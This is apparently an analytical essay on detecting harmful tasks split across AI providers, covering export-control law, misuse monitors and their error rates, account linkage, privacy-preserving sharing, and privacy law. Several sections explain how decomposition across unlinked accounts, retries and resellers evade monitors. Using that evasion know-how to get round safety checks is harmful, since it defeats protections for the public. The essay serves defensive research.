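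It was also doubtful that using a model on Anthropic's computers counted as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

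Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that such an order might control. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They fit export law best, but they stay on the company's servers when somebody uses the model online. The second is dangerous answers, which arguably count as "technology" if somebody needs them to develop a controlled item. The third and broadest is any use of the model by a foreigner. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

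Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter required a licence for the two models but did not mention individual answers or any controlled item that those answers might help someone make. The government was therefore claiming that it could treat access to a powerful model as an export, not that every prompt and reply is one. Nothing in the letter suggested that harmless replies become an export when a user combines them.

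A rule that covered individual answers would be very hard to follow. Just Security says that deciding whether technical information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result may depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. If a user split a task among several companies, the expert would also need the other companies' answers. Lutnick's order avoided these problems by going by who users were instead of what they asked, but Anthropic could not check even that within hours.

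### Which designs could carry over

The caps on shipments and the reporting limit for cash would be the easiest rules to write for AI, but probably the least useful. Dollars can be added up because each is worth the same, but harmless questions have no common unit. A provider could count how often an unverified account asks about one narrow, sensitive subject, but that would mainly detect persistent users, including students revising for exams. The threshold for American content has the further problem that only the user knows what went into the finished product.

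Refusal sharing could also work for applications for special access. Like a licence application, an application to the vetted-access schemes at OpenAI or Anthropic includes a name, an institution and a reason. If one provider rejects a laboratory because its documents were forged, it could record the refusal, and a second provider could ask about it before making its own decision. A wait of ten working days would be reasonable for a laboratory that wants access for a year, but far too long for a question to a chatbot. This would stop dishonest applicants from looking for the least careful company, but it would not affect people who never apply and split their questions among ordinary accounts.

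The older, narrower kind of "is informed" letter could help with some of those people. If a government learned that a particular group was working on a weapon, it could tell every provider at once, and each could search its own records without showing them to the others. That works only when the government already has a suspect. The letters would also need some outside check, since a secretary can do a lot with a single page and no hearing, as the letter to Anthropic showed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

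Any such system would have to limit what its warnings contain. A notice that describes exactly what an applicant was trying to learn about a pathogen might itself be controlled information, and sending it to a foreign colleague could be an export, the legal risk Hersman described. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. A notice that gave only the applicant, the general subject and the reason for refusal would mostly avoid the legal problem.

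A law modelled on the structuring offence would make it a crime to divide a task among providers to get round their safeguards. It would need no new monitoring. But the $10,000 banking limit is public, whereas providers keep the details of their filters secret and change them often. A chemist who rewords a refused question and tries another company is also getting round a safeguard, and most such chemists have done nothing wrong. Congress would have to limit the offence to people who intended to cause serious harm, and American law already makes it a crime to try to develop a chemical or biological weapon. For those weapons, at least, the new offence would add little except a way to charge people whose intentions prosecutors could not prove.

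## Whether fragments can be recognised and linked across providers

Software is fairly good at recognising which AI requests are parts of a dangerous project when an expert has described the danger in advance. Linking those requests to one person is much harder, and sharing information between companies depends on it. A bank, by comparison, can add up cash deposits because it knows whose they are.

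### How history-based monitoring works

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a monitor that Anthropic built when it first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024. Nobody can tell from a single request to click a button on a website whether the user is testing the site or defrauding advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

The monitor therefore works in stages. A model summarises each request and its answer in a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), noting what the user seemed to want and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so the model can write a report on a single user's activity, cite the exchanges that support it, and assign the user to a harm tier. Staff read the most worrying reports, check the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and decide whether to warn or ban the user.

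Anthropic's staff judged 96 per cent of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to assess harm. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not mentioned. But Sumers and colleagues give no detection rate for the whole system. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), monitors averaged only 72 per cent accuracy, and summarising improved that by only 4 per cent at most.

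A provider can look for split tasks by scoring what each answer adds to a particular ability. Suppose it wanted to find people planning surprise parties. Its experts might list four things a planner needs: a hall, a cake, a guest list and an excuse to get the guest of honour there. An answer that supplies one of them scores a point. The provider adds up each customer's points and has a human review any customer who reaches three.

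A plain total would also flag a baker who asked for three cake recipes. Counting each item once is better because it leaves the baker with one point. A professional events organiser would still reach four points in a morning, and the reviewer would have to notice that the requests are part of the customer's job.

A user's history may not fit into the monitor's prompt, so the provider must choose which requests to keep. In their 2025 benchmark study, Brown and colleagues kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones. With the larger of two monitoring models, this raised the chance of ranking a random harmful user above a random innocent one from 71 to 86 per cent. But when they set the monitor to catch 90 per cent of harmful users, more than four in five of the people it flagged were innocent.

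### The Magnet test

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a permanent record of which items on an expert's checklist each user has obtained, counting each item once. After every session, a model reads the answers the user received and marks the items they contain. It ignores the user's stated purpose, since a user can lie about that. The monitor flags anyone who has obtained enough items for any one kind of attack.

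The harmful histories came from AI agents attempting two tasks, a phishing kit and a simple incendiary weapon, with nine commercial models. The harmless histories were ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attempts at the same tasks. Splitting a task across separate sessions raised the average success rate from 18.7 to 37.4 per cent, but made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

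Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 histories, half of them harmful. One of these other monitors judged each session alone, and the other picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together. The published scores correspond to the following counts.

| Monitor | Harmful histories caught | Harmless histories flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
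| One session at a time | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 (1.8%) |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 (3.6%) |

Looking across sessions clearly helped. Magnet caught 51 more harmful histories than the session-by-session monitor and flagged only three more harmless ones. It led the 20-message monitor by five histories, which could easily be chance, but it performed better when a history contained a lot of repeated material.

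The test favoured Magnet because the experts had written checklists for the same attacks that the histories contained. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that such a monitor detects only dangers that somebody has already broken down into parts. They also assumed that each attacker used one account, and left attacks that use several accounts or several companies' models to future work.

### Why small error rates still flag many innocent people

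Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, which is far better than Magnet's results. It will flag 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is malicious. At half an hour each, reviewing them all would take about 5,000 hours. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 110,000.

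Magnet's false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent would flag about 360,000 innocent accounts. The true number would probably be lower, since some of the harmless histories behind that rate were failed attacks and most customers never attempt one. But assuming that ordinary customers are easier to classify is not enough to justify a rate of one in 110,000.

How strongly questions about several suspicious topics suggest harmful intent depends on whether interest in one topic is related to interest in the others. If four topics each interest 1 per cent of users and the interests are unrelated, the chance that a given user asks about all four is one in 100 million. A provider with 10 million users would then expect only 0.1 users to do so by coincidence, and anyone who did would look suspicious.

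Suppose the 10 million include 50,000 students on a relevant course, each with a 30 per cent chance of asking about any one of the topics. About 405 will ask about all four (50,000 × 0.3⁴). The share of all users who ask about each topic could still be 1 per cent, because the students make up only 15,000 of the 100,000 people who ask about it. A provider that knew only these overall shares would expect to flag almost nobody, but would flag a few hundred students. Even if all 100 malicious users asked about all four topics, they would be about a fifth of the people flagged.

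Pooling records makes this harder. If the students divide their questions at random between two providers, only about 51 of the 405 will ask the same provider about all four topics. Once the providers combine their records, all 405 will reach the threshold. Pooling makes people who split a harmful task between companies easier to detect for the same reason, so a pooled monitor that catches more of them is not necessarily better at telling them from students.

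### Linking requests by what they have in common

A provider can sometimes link requests from different accounts without knowing who owns them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups requests across accounts by meaning. It converts each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and adds the request to the nearest existing group. When a group accumulates enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack. About 99 per cent of requests skip this review, so most users would notice no delay.

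The monitor was tested on simulated hacking campaigns hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent, it caught 65.8 per cent of the campaigns, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55 per cent. Both did better when there were only ten times as many harmless conversations. The monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and real campaigns would be much rarer than one in a hundred.

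The false-alarm rate is also a bigger problem than it looks, because it applies to each conversation. If the errors were independent, someone who had 50 conversations would have about an even chance of being wrongly refused at least once.

This approach suits hacking, where one operation produces many requests about the same target or software. Anthropic has caught a real campaign by joining evidence from separate sessions. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the attackers had divided operations against thirty victims into small tasks that looked defensive. But the parts of a split task don't have to resemble each other. If someone planning a party asked about hiring a hall and ordering a cake, a monitor that groups requests by meaning would put each request with others about halls or cakes and miss the connection between them.

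### One person or several strangers

Suppose three new accounts ask about a hall, a cake and an excuse. They may belong to three strangers or to one person planning a surprise party. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, the monitor cannot block the planner without also blocking the strangers. The cases differ only in what happens to the answers after they leave the provider, and the monitor has no record of that.

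*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any monitor that has only the provider's own records. Even a more capable model that interprets each request perfectly cannot derive the missing fact from those records.

They also calculated how many innocent requests a provider would have to block. In their simplest case there are 91 harmful tasks made up of 365 parts, and for each part there is one innocent request that the provider cannot tell from the attacker's. Blocking a single part is enough to stop a task, but the provider must then block the innocent request for that part as well. Stopping all 91 tasks therefore means blocking 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 25 per cent. If the provider is willing to block only *B* innocent requests, and stopping everything would require *D*, the best it can do is

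$$\text{share of attacks that succeed} = 1 - \frac{B}{D}$$

With a limit of 1 per cent, *B* is 3.65 and *D* is 91, so about 96 per cent of attacks succeed. This assumes that the attacker tries each part only once.

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on programming tasks, with 11,393 innocent requests for the same parts. They allowed each policy to block at most 1 per cent of those requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. No policy gave reliable protection within these limits. The best practical one let 97.6 per cent of attacks through in the main test, and an adapted version of the monitor that groups requests by meaning blocked almost nothing. For comparison, a hypothetical monitor with a record of which answers went to the same person stopped every attack without blocking any innocent requests.

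That comparison is the best technical argument for account linkage, though the test was deliberately hard. Sun and colleagues created innocent requests to match every part of every task, and they do not claim that real traffic looks like this. Real offenders also make mistakes, such as using the same card twice. The proof applies only to people who leave no usable link between their accounts, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

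Their results were better when the innocent requests came from established accounts and the attacks from new ones. A monitor that treated new accounts as more suspicious could then stop every first attempt while blocking only about 0.8 per cent of the matching innocent requests. The protection weakened if users could try again after a refusal. With two attempts per part, 37 per cent of attacks succeeded, and with sixteen, 92 per cent did.

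### What stronger identity checks would change

If each new account required a passport or a verified bank card, people could not open accounts so freely, and a provider could link one person's accounts. Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that changing accounts already takes some effort and can itself look unusual. They suggest that providers might build on banks' identity checks.

The checks would also keep out people without suitable documents and deter some with private questions. The provider would have to protect the identity records. A group whose members each used their own passport would still pass, as would somebody using another person's account.

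Limiting the checks to the most powerful models or the most sensitive subjects would spare most customers, but someone splitting a task might then never encounter a check.

Identity checks at two companies do not link a person's accounts unless the companies compare the results. Some digital credentials let people prove they have only one account without revealing their name. A credential that gives each company a different code for the same person protects privacy but prevents the companies from recognising a shared customer. One that gives every company the same code lets them link anyone's accounts, including those of people who have done nothing suspicious. To detect tasks split between them, companies would need the second kind, or an authority that could connect the different codes when it had good reason.

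### What companies could share

The possible signals differ in how they link requests, and most of them expose something about innocent customers.

| Signal | What it catches | If the wording differs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Someone who signs up with the same name, email or phone number | Still works | The customer's identity, and that a company suspects them |
| Payment and network indicators | Accounts that share a card or an internet connection | Still works | Financial and location data, including that of people who share a connection |
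| Hashed prompts | Exact copies of a known prompt | Fails | Little, unless somebody can guess the prompt |
| Fingerprints of meaning | Reworded copies of a known prompt | Usually works | The approximate subject |
| Summaries or checklists | Different parts of one project, once something else has linked the accounts | Works | What the customer has been doing |
| Exact private matching | Entries that appear on both companies' lists | Fails if the entries are prompts | The matching entries |

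*Account details* are the simplest to compare, but a user can avoid a match by using a new email address. *Payment and network indicators* take more effort to change. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how the company traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI developers. Anthropic used internet addresses and technical data attached to requests, and in one campaign it also noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing. In some cases, other companies confirmed they had seen the same people on their own services.

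This shows that companies can link accounts across providers, at least when they have a lot of data. Those accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. Network addresses also produce false links, since thousands of students may share a university's connection.

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Identical texts give identical codes, but adding one comma changes the code completely. Two companies can therefore compare hashes of known attack prompts without sending each other the prompts. Hashing is a weak way to hide short or common prompts, because anybody can hash a list of likely ones and look for a match.

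*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a way to fingerprint suspicious prompts so that they still match after rewording. The software removes names and other personal details from a prompt and turns the rest into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An embedding can reveal much of the original text, so the software keeps only the sign of each number, which gives a string of ones and zeros. It then flips some of the digits at random. Two prompts match if their strings differ in few enough places.

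All three work at Microsoft, which runs several AI services that may not show each other their users' prompts. The fingerprints would let one service warn another. In tests with reworded attack prompts, the method recognised 95 per cent of the pairs, and 92 per cent of its matches were correct. An older kind of fingerprint recognised 80 per cent of the pairs, and 75 per cent of its matches were correct. The strongest privacy setting, which flipped about 44 per cent of the digits, produced 821 false matches, compared with 36 for the weakest.

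Gill and colleagues want to find two versions of the same attack, but detecting a split task requires linking different requests from the same person. A fingerprint of a question about cakes would match everybody else's questions about cakes, but not the same person's question about a hall. Companies could use fingerprints to warn each other about a known set of parts, but each part on its own would mostly match innocent people's requests.

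*Summaries* work better because they can include the purpose of a request. Anthropic restricts access to its summaries as tightly as to the original conversations, which suggests they reveal a lot. A Magnet-style checklist would reveal less. One provider could report that a customer had obtained items two and four, and another could add item one. Both would need the same checklist and a way to confirm that the customer was the same.

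### Comparing lists without revealing them

*Private set intersection* lets two companies find the entries that are on both their lists without showing each other the rest. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) mentions that it is already used to find which of a person's contacts use an app and to check passwords against lists of stolen ones.

In one common design, each company scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling does not affect the result, so an email address on both lists ends up as the same code. Neither company can unscramble the other's remaining entries. If one company has 1,000 suspicious addresses, the other has 800, and twelve appear on both lists, the companies can learn those twelve and nothing about the others.

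The method protects the lists but does not improve the data in them, so it cannot match two different email addresses that belong to one person. Unless somebody checks the entries, a dishonest company could also submit its whole customer list to find out which of its customers a rival suspects.

Comparing lists of flagged customers could remove most false alarms under generous assumptions. Suppose two providers have the same 10 million customers, including 100 culprits, and each runs a monitor that catches 90 per cent of culprits and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. If the monitors' errors are independent, both lists will include about 81 of the culprits and only ten innocent people. But the monitors are likely to wrongly flag the same biologists. And somebody who splits a task gives each provider only part of it, so neither monitor may flag them. The providers could lower their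 thresholds, but that would add many more innocent people to both lists.

Fuzzy private matching would find entries that are similar but not identical, such as the fingerprints of two reworded prompts. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) describes it as at a fairly early stage, with efficiency problems that hinder practical use. Even a fast version might miss the parts of a split task, because they may not resemble each other.

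### Resellers that hide the customer

Some customers pay a reseller, which sends their requests to the provider through its own accounts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls unauthorised services like this "shadow APIs" and attributes their growth to regional restrictions and high prices. Many of their users are probably researchers and students who cannot get or afford official access. Anthropic found one reseller network, with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, that mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

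A reseller can mislead a monitor by spreading one customer's requests over many accounts, so that no account has the full set. It can also put many customers' requests into one account, so that they appear to come from a single person. If 200 people share an account and each has a 1 per cent chance of asking about each of four topics, there is a 56 per cent chance that the account will cover all four. With 1,000 people, it is almost certain.

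Identity checks would give the provider the account holder's name, but the account holder may know nothing about the person sending the requests. A provider can require authorised resellers to label each end user, as OpenAI allows business customers to do, but a reseller already breaking the rules has no reason to label users honestly.

A legitimate service that offers several companies' models through one account can link a customer's requests across those models more easily than any of the companies can. It could therefore run a history-based monitor without the rival companies exchanging any information. That would help only with customers who used the service for the whole task.

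### An experiment on pooled detection

None of these studies tested whether detection improves when providers pool their signals. Researchers could adapt the method of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, who inserted simulated attacks into recorded traffic and replayed it to each monitor. The researchers would design harmless projects to stand in for dangerous ones, split each among three providers, and hide the parts in the histories of consenting users. Those users should include many students and specialists who ask about the same subjects.

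The first test would give each provider the best monitor it could run alone, including good linkage of its own accounts. A second test would give a monitor the three providers' combined records and a correct list of which accounts belonged to the same person. No real system could link accounts so reliably, but the test would show the most that pooling could achieve. Further tests would replace the list with signals that companies could actually exchange, such as payment indicators, checklists or private matches.

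Every version would have to flag the same total number of innocent people. Otherwise a pooled monitor might catch more projects only because it flagged more people. The main result would be the share of projects each version flagged before the user received the last part.

If true identities made little difference, companies would have no reason to build a system for exchanging weaker evidence. If true identities helped a lot but payment indicators did not, improving linkage would help more than improving the models that read requests. The researchers should also repeat the tests with projects whose checklists the monitors had not seen, since Magnet's experts knew in advance what they were looking for.

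About 370 projects for each version would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 55 per cent from one of 65 per cent, and fewer might be enough if every version were tested on the same projects. Measuring the rate of false alarms would need far more data. With 100,000 innocent histories, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within a fifth. To measure a rate of one in 100,000 equally well, the researchers would need about 10 million histories, which probably only the providers could supply.

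## What privacy and surveillance law allows

A signal that identifies the right person can help other providers only if the company that has it may legally share it. Suppose a user asks provider A a series of questions over three weeks, and A's reviewers find the questions worrying when read together. Provider A closes the account but expects the user to turn to provider B. It could send B the text of the conversations. It could send a *hashed identifier*, a code calculated from the user's email address, which B can compare with the codes for its own customers. Or it could describe the pattern in general terms, without any information about the user.

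### Telling a rival and telling the government

The main American law here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Its section 2702 (title 18 of the U.S. Code) forbids a provider that serves the public from knowingly giving the *contents* of a customer's stored communications to "any person or entity", which includes provider B as well as the police. Provider A may give other customer records, such as an email address or log-in times, to anyone except the government, which may receive them only if an exception applies.

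Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so the ban also covers summaries of the chats. A hashed email address is only a record, and A may generally send it to B. But B needs to know why the code matters. If A adds a label naming the subject of the questions, a court might treat the label as contents, because it tells B something about what the user wrote. A label such as "suspected misuse" is safer but much less helpful. The general description raises the fewest problems, at least if A has drawn it from many accounts. A description that closely follows one user's questions is nearer to a summary of that user's chats.

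The ban on disclosing contents has exceptions. Provider A may disclose them with the user's consent, or when disclosure is necessary to protect its own rights or property. It may also disclose them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. This exception does not cover disclosure to other companies, so if A thought the user was about to attack somebody, it could use the exception to send the chats to the FBI but not to the company whose model the user was now consulting. Three weeks of harmless-looking questions will seldom look like an emergency.

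The exception for rights and property suits distillation better than split tasks. A company that warns others about a competitor copying its model is plainly protecting its own property. When somebody splits a harmful task among providers, the victims are usually members of the public, and once Provider A has closed the account, warning Provider B mostly protects B's service. Provider A could argue that it might face lawsuits over the answers it has already given, but that argument is weak. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies more freedom to warn each other, but only about cyberattacks.

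### Whether the Act covers AI chats

Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computing. It covers companies that let people send electronic communications and companies that store or process data for customers. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that AI providers fall into one or both groups. She points out that for more than twenty years courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, although no human is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. A prompt is much like a search query, and she thinks the model's reply counts as contents too.

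The government seems to agree, or at least to act as if it does. In September 2025 federal investigators in a child-exploitation case obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user who had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The suspect had mentioned the prompt to an undercover agent. The warrant application cited the Stored Communications Act, though Pfefferkorn admits that an agent may have copied the wording from an old email warrant.

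There is a serious argument that the Act does not protect many AI chats. It protects data held for storage or processing only if the provider is not allowed to use the contents for any other service. Many AI companies train models on consumer chats, and all the large ones examine chats for misuse. In 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta because they used customers' content for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision. If other courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a privacy law would oddly give more freedom to share customers' chats to the companies that made more use of them.

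Lawyers mostly expect the Act to apply. Speakers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought many chatbots probably met both of the Act's definitions, and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* concludes that the Act probably stops people from using civil subpoenas to get chats from AI companies. But judges have not been especially protective of chats in other disputes. When OpenAI resisted handing over 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case, a federal judge reasoned that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. The logs had to be stripped of identifying details, so they would be useless for warning B about a particular person.

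### What users have agreed to

Consent would solve most of A's problem, and providers look for it in their privacy policies. OpenAI's 2025 policy said it could share personal data with "industry peers" for purposes including preventing illegal activity and protecting the public. Few users probably noticed those two words. The policy also limited such sharing to what the law allows, so relying on the policy to make the sharing lawful would be circular.

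In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant wanted to keep documents made with Claude confidential. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Claude Is Not an Attorney*, Judge Rakoff held that users could not treat their chats as confidential because Anthropic's policy put them on notice that it reserved a right to disclose data to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". His ruling was about legal privilege, though, and users can know that a company might disclose their data without agreeing to it. De Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether a privacy policy is enough to establish consent.

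Providers also make promises about government requests. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives user content to law enforcement, while xAI's policy mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. A company that breaks such a promise risks a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The Commission's staff warned in 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous. So sending B a hashed email address could be deceptive if A tells users that it shares only anonymous information, even though the Stored Communications Act permits it.

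### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict a company that searches its own records for its own reasons. Under the *private-search doctrine*, if A's staff read the worrying questions and report them, the police may generally examine what the staff have already examined.

The private search exception to the warrant requirement applies less reliably when only software has examined the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse, but no employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have been designing monitors that show their staff less of what business customers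 write, so a police officer who opened a flagged conversation might be the first person to read it.

A private search also becomes a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. Courts on the West Coast ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or to serve its own ends. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the court accepted that Yahoo had investigated child exploitation on its service for its own reasons, although the law required it to report what it found. "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching," the court said. De Mello Barreto quotes this line to support a similar reporting duty for AI companies.

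The Supreme Court has been stricter where officials wanted the search to happen. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test certain workers for drugs. The Court still applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it favored testing, and wanted to see the results. It then upheld the warrantless tests on safety grounds.

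*Skinner* complicates most plans that give the government a part in cross-provider sharing. Hersman's centre would remove legal obstacles and give officials access to the companies' findings. Her ban on using the material to punish anyone would help by weakening the suspicion that companies are gathering evidence for prosecutors. If instead the government made permission to sell a model depend on searching users' chats and handing over the results, it would be hard to call the searches private. A court might treat even a private clearing house as governmental. In 2016 an appeals court held that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives reports from online services, was a governmental entity because of the powers and duties Congress had given it.

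In the case of A and B, much depends on who starts the search. If A's warning prompts B to search its own records, no official is involved. If an official gives B a name and asks it to read that person's chats, B is probably acting as a government agent, and the official needs a warrant. An intermediate case is a government notice that describes a dangerous pattern and lets each company decide what to do. This becomes legally riskier if officials then call to ask what the companies found.

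### The mosaic theory in search law

A separate question is whether collecting many small pieces of information can count as a search even if collecting any one of them does not. This version of the mosaic theory gets its name and some of its reasoning from the secrecy cases, but it limits the government.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the appeals court in Washington held that the police's use of a GPS device to follow a man's car for 28 days, taken as a whole, was a search. Anyone might have seen him on a particular trip, but the court thought it practically impossible that a stranger would have seen them all. It also reasoned that a month of trips can reveal things a single trip does not, as when a woman visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a shop for baby supplies.

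The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and ruled against the police on the narrower ground that they had trespassed by attaching the device. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that accepted something like the mosaic theory. Justice Alito and three others thought long-term tracking was a search and short-term tracking was not. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements.

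Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, urged courts to reject the mosaic theory. Judges had always examined an investigation one step at a time. If an officer moves a stereo to read its serial number and then writes the number down, a court considers the two acts separately. Under the mosaic theory, a judge would first have to decide which acts to group. Kerr asked how long the police may watch before a mosaic forms, which methods of surveillance count towards it, and whether the work of different officers or agencies should be grouped together. He also doubted that a judge could describe a mosaic precisely enough to put it in a warrant. He thought the technology would be obsolete by the time courts had answered these questions. He preferred a rule that certain steps are always searches.

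The same difficulties would arise if the government collected signals from AI companies. Somebody would have to decide whether a report from one company in March and a report from another in November belong together, and whether to add police records to them.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records from the phone company was a search. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be. The government relied on this in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), arguing that two hours of location data was too little to be a search. The case concerned a bank robbery in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine and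 then three, and Google supplied the names of those three, who included Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June the Court rejected that argument. Justice Kagan wrote that Fourth Amendment protection does not begin only when an intrusion goes too far. She asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then again from 12:30. The Court also refused to treat Chatrie as having given up his privacy by letting Google keep the data. It sent the question of whether the warrant was good enough back to the appeals court.

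Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice, since no one needs to add up days of tracking if two hours are enough. The decision is also close in form to the rule Kerr had asked for, although his 2026 brief supported the government. He later called the opinion surprising and expansive, and said in a comment published by Stanford Law School that people might now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than at home.

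### How *Chatrie* bears on AI chats

*Chatrie* was about location, and the Court did not rule on chats. In May the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found that federal courts apparently had not decided whether people can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. The obstacle to such an expectation is the *third-party doctrine*, which holds that a person who voluntarily gives information to a company, as bank customers do, cannot object when the company gives it to the government. Pennsylvania's supreme court used such reasoning in 2025 when it held that people generally have no expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, thought search histories still fell squarely within the doctrine.

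But the majority's reasoning also applies well to chats. The majority compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. Most chatbot users can reread and delete their conversations, much as Google's users could edit their location history. De Mello Barreto, writing in 2025, thought the weakest part of the case for protecting chats was that users choose to type them. *Chatrie* weakens that objection, because Kagan pointed out that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires some choice of that kind.

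An older decision, *United States v. Warshak* (2010), may help users more. In that case, an appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain the contents of emails from a provider. An analysis in Best Lawyers argues that a prompt is content in exactly the same sense. If courts agree, the government will need a warrant for even a single conversation, and courts won't have to decide how many conversations it can collect before the mosaic theory requires one.

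The mosaic theory would still matter for the hashed identifiers, because a court that looked at each one separately might find no search. An official could learn almost nothing from one identifier, but a central body that received them from every provider could learn which AI services a person used, when they changed services, and how often each company had become suspicious of them.

The argument for monitoring combinations of requests is that harmless questions can reveal a plan when somebody reads them together. If that is true, the same monitoring that reveals a weapon project in one person's chats will reveal a pregnancy or a failing business in another's. A government lawyer therefore cannot easily tell Congress that the combination reveals a great deal and then tell a judge that it reveals too little to count as a search.

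Civil-liberties groups that say combined records would expose people's lives in detail can hardly also say that combining records would never expose a plot. They can consistently believe that the surveillance would be both intrusive and useful. The law's procedure for such searches is to make the government persuade a judge.

With today's monitors, that could be difficult. A judge may issue a warrant only if there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. In the earlier example of a provider with ten million accounts, fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts was malicious, so a flag alone would fall far short of that standard. Investigators would need further evidence, such as a purchase or a threat.

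Google's experience supports EFF's warning that stored data attracts demands. The company received 982 warrants in 2018 to identify phones that had been near a crime scene, and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025 it moved the location records onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies should learn from this and resist broad demands to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt.

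### The same warning in Europe

If the user lives in France, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. It covers *personal data*, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and does not distinguish between contents and records as American law does. Provider A needs a *lawful basis* both for its own monitoring and for telling B.

The most likely legal basis for the sharing is *legitimate interests*. Provider A or B must have a genuine interest, such as keeping weapon-makers off its service. The sharing must be necessary for that purpose, and the user's rights must not outweigh the provider's interest. The GDPR's preamble mentions preventing fraud and securing networks as legitimate interests, but not stopping people from combining harmless answers.

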